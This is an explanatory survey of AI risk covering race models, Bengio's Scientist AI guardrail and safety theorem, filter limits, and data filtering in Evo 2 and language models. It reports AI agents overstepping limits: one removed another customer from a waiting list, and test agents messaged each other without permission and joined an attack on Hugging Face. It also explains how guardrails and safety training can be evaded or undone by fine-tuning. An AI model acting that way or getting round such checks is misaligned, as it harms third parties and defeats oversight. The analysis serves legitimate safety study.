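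Actors can also keep their own opinions but let a law or a majority vote decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and resumed under guidelines from the Asilomar conference of February 1975. National laws may only shift the problem from researchers to countries, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the research. It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among those able to take the step excludes anyone who thought the technology was a bad idea and so never acquired it.

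Some people doubt that the curse needs correcting. Much progress has come from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among colleagues on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be more memorable than failed ones, and that even if acting alone has done more good than harm, this may be because people used to defer too much to authority. The blog post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends the mavericks, and another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, objects that the curse is not a flaw of agents in general. The threshold calculation shows that agents who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of the curse, but less careful actors are the least likely to do that calculation.

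### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

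A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ = 4, the gap in ability between the best and worst possible teams is four times as large as the most a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

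Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was.

This setting has the simplest solution. All teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also adds a disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

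s = µ/(en), or 1 if µ/(en) is above 1.

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Risk rises with the number of teams because a team with many rivals will probably lose, so its own lack of precautions will rarely cause a disaster, while a small gain in speed is worth as much as before.

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones are more careful. When everything is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. The formulas give these risks of disaster:

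| µ | e | Teams | Nobody knows | Own capability known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, and more teams usually raise it. The exception in the table is the drop from 5% to 4% when teams know only their own capability. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

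*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms racing to build artificial general intelligence divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and a disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them.

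### Does it help to know how far rivals have got?

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the danger grows as teams know more. Complete ignorance is never worse than the other settings, but with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, teams that know everything are safer than teams that know only their own capability.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, a lead only improves the odds of winning, and a number m sets by how much. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 1 and 95% at m = 6. Making both states' capabilities public is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own, but only in very decisive races, above about m = 6 for the values plotted. When capabilities are public, the states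 cut corners on safety if they are close and take more care if they are far apart. As m falls, luck plays a larger role and cutting corners gains less, and states in a close public race become careful much faster than states that know only their own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two historical cases. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and quickly built its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, gave public proof of Soviet progress and set off the Space Race. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they were chosen to illustrate the model, not to test it.

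In both models, the teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Real developers can, and in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a firm can go, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the danger is small compared with the profits, but if it is large they can keep pace with safety research without any outside authority. Either outcome can last when the danger is between these levels.

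In this middle range, secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm can hide its progress for a time L, until it releases the new model. By secretly going at full speed, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With a delay of six months and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. If the delay is longer than a certain threshold, firms do better by cheating, and restraint breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with evaluators who work inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR. Openness makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it, because racing remains a possible outcome however short the delay is.

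More openness can do harm at first. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart development once they stop. If firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster. But when firms trust each other only moderately, faster detection can initially make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. Even faster detection removes this problem.

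*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so its severity doesn't affect a player's choice between waiting and deploying. Severity does affect that choice in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same. The models differ largely in whether one side's restraint changes what the other side does.

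*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people respond to each other's choices in the way mutual restraint requires. Its participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move. They were also more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, which fits poorly with the idea that laggards take fewer risks once they know their position. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, moderately hostile laggards hold off from using a risky technology until they catch up.

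The case for openness among developers looks stronger than it did in 2013, because leading companies release models often and watch one another closely. But these companies may become less open. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would lengthen the delay that Fudenberg and Koh want to shorten.

### Users of a shared predictor

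The unilateralist's curse applies almost unchanged to users of a shared predictor, who don't need to be ahead of anyone and lose very little by asking a careless question. It applies to developers too, since even responsible ones are likely to disagree about what is safe. The formula also covers malicious users, because p can be the chance that a user does something dangerous for any reason. But the remedies depend on good intentions, since a stricter threshold or a vote won't stop a user who wants to cause harm.

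Users also differ in how much risk they pose. Suppose 99 users each have a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and one has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 28%. Making the 99 perfectly safe lowers it only to 20%, while excluding the reckless one lowers it to 9%. This is an argument for vetting users, provided that vetting can identify the reckless one.

The weakest assumption is that one act is enough to cause a catastrophe. This fits the release of a virus, but not a firm that runs bad advertisements. For ordinary carelessness, adding up many small harms makes more sense than estimating the chance of a single catastrophe.

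The race model fits developers better than users, because most users aren't competing for one prize. Some are, such as trading firms using the same predictor and racing to the same profit. Sharing a predictor makes their abilities more equal, which corresponds to a low µ in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. As µ approaches zero, teams with any enmity toward each other take no precautions.

Their model also leaves out the less careful follower, since only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and both states' precautions affect the risk equally. States that would cut corners even if only the winner's precautions mattered then choose half the safety level they would have chosen in that case. This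 is because each state bears all the drawbacks of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is, not on how many people use the technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, the risk comes only from development, so it ends when development stops. But users would keep asking predictors questions after development stopped. Even if the leading developers kept an agreement to pause, N could still grow as slower developers caught up and copies spread.

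## Scientist AI: a predictor designed to have no goals

Careless and malicious users can do harm even if their predictor has no aims. If training has also given it hidden goals, ordinary questions from careful users become dangerous too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI to remove this second danger. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, is scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing the idea. In July 2026 his team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal argument that the design is safe. The argument specifies the conditions that training would have to meet, but it does not give a finished algorithm for some steps.

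Bengio and colleagues think people risk losing control of an AI only if it has three properties: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could act only by giving probabilities. A less careful user can easily add goals and the ability to act, because a goal can be written in one line of a program and an internet connection provides many ways to act. Scientist AI would supply the intelligence, which is the most expensive of the three to develop.

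### Claims, facts and rewards

A language model that learns to continue human text may also learn to imitate human motives, including self-preservation. Scientist AI's training data would therefore record most text as something a source said. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. It is true that the FAQ stated this, but the claim that the Earth is accelerating upward is a separate statement with its own probability. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

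During training, the system has to explain why each recorded claim was made, and it must always consider the explanation that the claim is true. Another explanation might be that the speaker was in a job interview and wanted the job. A user could then ask how likely a drug is to be safe and get an estimate of that probability, rather than of what people usually write about the drug. The method has to work even in subjects where the data contains few direct measurements. The 2026 paper treats this as an assumption that researchers still need to test.

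The ideal answer to each question is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a set of starting assumptions that favour simple theories. Suppose two equally simple theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that a new chemical is poisonous. A model trained in the ordinary way may settle on either theory and answer confidently. The posterior averages over both and gives a 50% probability that the chemical is poisonous. This probability can still be wrong, but it doesn't depend on any wish to please or influence anyone.

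This would help with the careless questions in Hubinger and colleagues' 2023 argument. Instead of asking for the text of a future alignment paper, which a manipulative AI might have written, a user could describe a proposed solution and ask whether it works. But in principle, anyone can recover ordinary text prediction from the system by asking, for each possible next word, how likely a document is to continue with it. The 2026 paper mentions this to show that the design loses no ability. It also means a careless user could still have the system write the most likely alignment paper of 2060, with all the dangers of the older method.

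Bengio and colleagues would also have the system reject questions with extremely improbable premises. They reason that P(Y | X) equals P(X and Y) divided by P(X), which is 0/0 when X has probability zero, so any answer fits. A strict enough check would stop a careless user from asking for a full solution to alignment within a year, but it might also stop a careful user from asking about a nuclear war that the predictor considers very unlikely.

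Training must never reward the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If a developer rewarded a system whenever a company the system predicted would fail went bankrupt, the system could earn rewards with forecasts that frighten the company's lenders. Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle avoided this by earning rewards only when nobody read its answer. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of records and receive no rewards after release. Under this rule, its developers also could not test several versions on the public and keep the one whose forecasts did best. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked most would break the rule, perhaps without noticing.

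A separate scaffold makes any choices that remain. One such choice arises when more than one forecast could make itself true. For example, publishing a 5% chance that a bank will fail this week may keep depositors calm, while publishing a 90% chance makes them withdraw their money. The scaffold would choose between these forecasts by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one. But a fund that had bet against the bank and ran its own copy of the system could write a rule that prefers the more harmful one.

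### What the theorem bounds

The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* bounds the probability that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. The designers name a harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how much the whole system may raise the chance of H compared with a system that never answers. A predictor counts as dangerous if it exceeds this limit even with its guardrail on.

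The next step is to sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion in any band was dangerous at the start, and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

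The proof takes only a few lines, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that R and C are small. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm requires many wrong safety judgments that all favour the same plan. In its example, a chatbot could seriously harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

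The paper gives this number only for a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One predictor's errors could easily have a common cause. Suppose 1% of predictors in a band treat flattery as harmless, and this mistake causes all 10,000 wrong judgments. R would then be at least 1%. The paper's reasoning is much stronger for harms that need many unrelated errors than for those that one widespread misconception could cause.

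The argument about C relies on the rule about rewards. Training that ignores consequences does not directly favour predictors that cause H, although it might favour them by accident. The 2025 paper adds that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe. Each extra bit of description halves the theory's starting probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones, which might show that R is too large, but finding none would not prove that R is small. The safety case also assumes that the ideal predictor would stay within the limit with its guardrail on, and that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the result.

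All this applies only to a developer who follows the recipe. Someone who has the weights and fine-tunes the predictor to make money breaks the rule about rewards, so the theorem gives no assurance. A rival may also be reluctant to follow the recipe. Hubinger and colleagues expected ordinary predictors to spread easily, but even a company with a strong language model would have to train the full version of Scientist AI from scratch on the new type of record.

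LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If that is right, even a selfish developer has a reason to want the predictor, but much less reason to want the guardrail, which makes the product answer fewer questions.

### The guardrail rule

Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the predictor how likely H is if the system releases the answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. It compares the two in log-odds. For a probability p,

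log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The guardrail withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α,

where α is a threshold chosen by the designers.

Suppose H is an epidemic from an engineered virus, and its probability is 0.1% if the system withholds the answer and 0.2% if the system releases the answer. The log-odds of H are −6.907 and −6.213, so releasing the answer raises them by about 0.69, which exceeds a threshold of 0.5 and means the answer is blocked.

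| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Rise in log-odds | Result with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.41 | Released |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | Withheld |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | Released |
| 50% | 65% | 0.62 | Withheld |

For rare harms, the rule depends mostly on the ratio between the two chances, so it is strict about unlikely catastrophes, which is probably what most people would want. It is more lenient about harms that are already likely. In the table, it releases an answer that adds 10 percentage points to a 50% risk but blocks one that adds 0.1 percentage points to a 0.1% risk.

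The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice. That makes sense for questions about viruses, but a doctor who asks about an overdose may need the answer urgently. The 2026 paper acknowledges that such cases need separate analysis.

Whether a guardrail prevents misuse depends on which harms its designers name. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked an AI agent whether it could move them up. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list. The user immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. If the named harm had been "another customer loses a booking", an accurate guardrail would have stopped the agent at any reasonable threshold, but one that only checked for epidemics would have let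 it go ahead. This user was careless at most, and careless users are unlikely to write a good list of harms themselves.

A complete list may be impossible anyway. According to the 2026 paper, a definition of harm that held up under strong pressure to find loopholes would arguably already solve the alignment problem. The paper argues that H need not be perfect for its purposes, because the definition affects only the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor has no goal that would make it look for loopholes. However, a malicious user has a reason to look for them.

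### How small permitted risks add up

The guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose the chance of an engineered epidemic is again 0.1%, and each answer raises its log-odds by 0.05, a tenth of the threshold. The guardrail releases every answer. If the increases add up, the chance is 0.16% after 10 answers, 1.2% after 50, about 13% after 100, and 96% after 200.

The increases may not simply add up. A second answer that repeats the first may add nothing, while two halves of a recipe may be useless separately and dangerous together. If the guardrail has a record of releasing the first half, it can detect that the second would complete the recipe. The 2026 paper makes this history an optional input to the guardrail. Even with a full history, a user could get the other half from a different company's predictor, whose answers the first guardrail has no access to. The paper's guarantee covers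 only a single predictor and leaves several interacting ones to future work.

The paper concedes that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. The wider safety argument therefore needs the further assumption, which is not part of the theorem, that the total effect stays within the limit for the whole system even with the ideal predictor. The builders of a real system would have to check this. One suggestion is to divide the limit among the answers. If the whole system is allowed to raise the log-odds by 0.5 and will answer 100 questions, each answer can raise them by 0.005. With a million questions, the limit per answer falls to 0.0000005, and no one is likely to estimate the effect of a single answer that precisely.

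A running total would work better, since most questions are unrelated to epidemics and would use up none of the allowance. But a few users with borderline questions could then exhaust it for everybody, including researchers working on vaccines. Resetting the total for each conversation would prevent this but bring back the original problem, because a patient user could open a new conversation. The paper lists both running totals and resets as possibilities for later work.

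### The limits of filters

A guardrail is a type of filter, and filters have mathematical limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that check a model's inputs or outputs without full access to its inner workings. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, the paper proves that a filter that runs much faster than the model can't protect some models, because it can't tell certain harmful requests from harmless ones. The paper also proves that a filter on outputs can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, when it is very hard to work out whether an answer would do harm.

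These results show that such models can exist, but not that any existing models are like this. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker used such a flaw to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

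Ball and colleagues also criticise Scientist AI by name. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system when an equally capable and more trustworthy one is available using similar computing power. That would be a good question for someone starting from nothing, but AI companies already have agents and customers who want them, so for now the realistic choice is between an agent with a guardrail and one without.

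Ball and colleagues also see no clear reason for a second Scientist AI to check the first if the first is already trustworthy, but the check is meant to prevent misuse. A trustworthy predictor gives true answers, including about how to make a virus more contagious, where accuracy is what makes an answer dangerous.

The result about weak filters does not apply to a guardrail as capable as the system it guards, but such a guardrail needs more computation. The rule requires at least three predictions for every answer: the answer, the chance of harm if the system releases it, and the chance of harm if it does not. If all three take the same amount of computation, an operator who removes the guardrail cuts the computing bill by two thirds. Careless operators would be tempted to do this even if they had nothing against safety.

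Disguised requests are another weakness, because the 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover questions designed to trick the system. According to the paper, the system should still have some protection against instructions hidden in a document, because it would record a line such as "ignore previous instructions" as part of the document's contents and have no reason to obey it.

### The predictor without its guardrail

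The predictor gives a probability for any question it is asked, and only the scaffold around it can withhold the answer. The 2026 paper advises against releasing the predictor without a guardrail because this "could lead to misuse", but anyone who has the weights can run the predictor without the guardrail.

Open-weight models already have this weakness. As Bengio said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, an April 2025 talk, people with the weights can delete the lines of code that contain safety conditions, or fine-tune the model to remove some of its safety training. Scientist AI would be even easier to misuse, because its predictor would contain no refusals to remove. Today's chatbots are trained to refuse some requests, so a person with the weights has to do at least a little work to undo that training.

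The guardrail's calculation would also be useful to an attacker. The guardrail needs a predictor that is good at estimating which answers and actions make H more likely, and the 2026 paper requires the training to include enough questions of this type. An attacker's program that plans how to bring about H needs the same estimates, and it would choose the options with the highest estimates, which are the ones the guardrail blocks.

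Bengio and colleagues warned from the start that a user could ask Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write propaganda aimed at particular voters. They also warned that a user could turn it into an agent, deliberately or not, by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. The predictor is supposed to keep no memory between questions, but a scaffold can store the answers and observations in a file.

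The formal argument of 2026 leaves these gaps open because it excludes people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm and agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero repeats both exclusions in its summary and adds that it is working on such agents. The theorem therefore won't cover some of the systems LawZero hopes to build, and those will need a separate argument.

Scientist AI would still make some careless use safer. A hospital that ran the complete system with its default settings would get a built-in guardrail and calibrated forecasts from a predictor with no motive to deceive it. If it used an ordinary chatbot instead, the hospital would have to worry about the chatbot's flattery and hidden goals as well as its own mistakes.

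### What the designers propose against misuse

When Bengio first outlined the idea in May 2023, a critic on an online forum objected that it would speed up technology without making the people who use it any more ethical, and suspected that an agent with good values might be better. Another commenter replied that preventing an AI from going wrong by itself is a different problem from preventing misuse, and that a solution to the first would be worth having anyway. This seems right, as long as nobody claims that such a solution also prevents misuse.

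Bengio and colleagues write that technical measures alone cannot deal with misuse or with users who turn the predictor into an agent, and they call for regulation, legal incentives and international treaties. At the April 2025 talk, someone asked how to convince the leading companies not to build agents. Bengio answered, "We're not going to be able to do that," and said that only regulation and governance could bring some wisdom to the situation.

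Lu and Bengio later made Scientist AI one of several layers of protection. The others include limits on the tools and network connections an agent can use, independent checks before important actions, and monitoring that the agent cannot detect or influence. They describe why a single layer is not enough. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents in a security test were sending each other messages without permission. The staff did not recognise the wider danger, and the tests continued until security monitoring led to a broader investigation on July 19. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Better predictions of harm would have been useful, but somebody would still have had to act on them. Organisations also have to choose to install all these layers, and the least careful organisations probably won't.

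Bengio and colleagues expect rules and treaties to reduce the danger but not remove it. Hostile actors might still turn a predictor into a dangerous agent. They suggest this is one reason humanity might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend it. They don't know whether such an agent is possible and would use Scientist AI to help find out.

The defence would have to be ready before the attacker's agent became too strong, so the careful side would need a sufficient head start. The defence would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. In the 2025 talk, Bengio warned that a few countries or companies could use even a safe superintelligence to dominate everyone else, and argued for treating advanced AI as a global public good.

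This concern about power is also an argument for releasing weights. Bengio said in the same talk that open-weight models spread power more widely and speed up research, including safety research by Bengio's group. But once such models have dangerous capabilities, Bengio sees no way to keep bad actors from using them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that developers lose control of a model when they release it.

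In its July 2026 announcement, LawZero does not say whether it would release Scientist AI's weights or code. The design would let it release the code for the scaffold and guardrail without the predictor's weights. Outsiders could then inspect that code and even reuse it with their own models. Releasing the weights would let anyone run the predictor without the guardrail, and if LawZero later found that the guardrail's threshold was too high, it could correct only the copies whose owners wanted the correction.

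## Biological and chemical predictors: leaving dangerous knowledge out

The estimates of harm that Scientist AI's guardrail needs would also help an attacker. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, had the same problem with a much simpler predictor. Its software, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them with trained predictors. Normally a molecule scores well if it is likely to act on a disease and badly if it is likely to be toxic. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software, which its scientists had never considered. As an experiment, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues made the software favour toxic molecules instead.

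Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that software running on a 2015 Mac produced about 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, although these nerve agents were not in the training data. Many of the others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers published an account in 2022 but withheld the details of their method.

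A toxicity predictor in effect ranks molecules by toxicity, so a poisoner can use it to find toxic molecules just as a drug designer uses it to avoid them. Better training data makes it more accurate for both purposes. The developer can't remove the harmful use, because predicting that a molecule is safe is the same task as predicting that it isn't toxic.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer drug design, points out that the experiment showed the software was easy to redirect, but not that the new molecules would be poisonous. Nobody made or tested any of them. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and explains that finding VX on the list was validation enough, and a reason to stop. The presence of VX is some evidence that the scores reflected toxicity, though they could still be wrong for molecules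 that nobody has made. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice, and that regulation could be premature.

Urbina and colleagues suggested a waiting list that would require users to prove their credentials before getting access to models, data or code. They also suggested offering such models through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer could then choose the users, limit how many molecules each could request at once and screen out toxic ones. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reproduces a longer list from 2023, which adds ethics training for computing students and a duty to mention possible misuse in publications.

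These rules would keep strangers away from MegaSyn, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals itself would have passed any credential check. Similar software was also freely available. Publishing the result was the kind of decision that the unilateralist's curse makes risky, although the team did not make it alone. The conference organisers approved the text in advance, and the journal's editor and reviewers cut further details after the team had censored itself. Ekins still asks whether the team should have published.

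### What the makers of Evo 2 left out

Access rules work only while the developer keeps the weights private. A developer who wants to release them can instead try to make sure the model never learns the dangerous knowledge.

The makers of Evo 2, a predictor for DNA, did this. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, built it with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. It works like a language model, except that its text is genomes and it predicts which of DNA's four letters comes next. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the largest version, which has 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They publicly released the weights, code and training data in February 2025.

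Before training, they removed the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of viruses that infect only bacteria. They then tested whether the removal had worked.

One test used perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N letters that actually came next,

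perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Evo 2 had a high perplexity on the excluded viruses, meaning it predicted their genomes poorly. A model that always gave the right letter a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that guessed evenly among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4.

Brixi and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 predicts which mutations are harmful. In bacterial and human proteins, the mutations to which the model assigns low probability tend to be the ones that do damage in laboratory measurements, which is a large part of what makes it useful. They found no such correlation for the proteins of viruses that infect humans. When they tried directly to get the model to write proteins of these viruses, the results were "effectively random".

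Brixi and colleagues warned that training the model further for a particular task might get around the exclusion. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that further training has since partly restored what the model lacked.

This matters because downloaded copies cannot be recalled. Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models from one website alone. The exclusion still protects against carelessness, because a laboratory that runs the unmodified model is unlikely to produce part of a human virus by accident. A malicious user has to find data, train the model and check the result, which takes more skill than typing a question but much less than building Evo 2.

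### Filtering the text of a language model

Genomes are labeled by species, so removing a class of viruses from the training data mostly means sorting by label. Language models learn from hundreds of millions of documents without such labels, and knowledge useful for weapons may be scattered through textbooks, news reports and forum posts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could also work for language models in *Deep Ignorance*.

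The researchers trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design and differed in which documents the researchers had removed from the training text. To avoid working with dangerous material, the researchers used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. It is a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

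The filter had two stages. A program first searched each training document for terms from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then identified which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

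O'Brien and colleagues tested a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5%.

It was hard to measure how little the filtered models knew. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model that knows nothing should get 25%, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%. The researchers discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance,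 perhaps because some clues remained. Their scores on unrelated subjects, including law, history and common sense, did not noticeably fall.

#### How much further training the effect withstood

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, as long as nobody changed the weights. When they trained the models further on text about the filtered subject, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

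| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Holds | Holds |
| Further training on ordinary text | Holds | Soon fails |
| Further training on the filtered subject | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Much weaker |
| The needed information is in the question | Fails | Holds |
| Both of the last two together | Fails | Fails |

The row about ordinary text matters most for careless users. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after the models were trained further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove such a safeguard without intending to or noticing. Training on those documents can't restore knowledge that the model never learned.

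The result is less reassuring about malicious users. Three hundred million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and the further training took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think suitable data may be a greater obstacle than computing. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and actually dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

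The team tried to teach the model falsehoods by having another model rewrite the relevant documents with errors and adding them to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary and so better at guessing.

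#### Why it fails when the question contains the information

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered models could use dangerous information that someone gave them. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question both with and without the summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the summary.

Filtering removed certain facts but left the models able to read a passage and reason about it, because that ability comes from the rest of the training text. Any safeguard that removed this ability would also make the model useless for ordinary work. An agent that can search the web may find a passage containing the missing facts without the user supplying it.

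The failure may matter less than it seems if the passage alone is dangerous, since a person who can find it can also read it without a model. This argument is weaker if the danger lies in combining many passages, which a capable model could do much faster than an untrained person.

O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for this weakness. A company that keeps its weights private could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and store that knowledge in a separate database. Everyone could use the model, but only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, would get it connected to the database.

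#### Facts and tendencies

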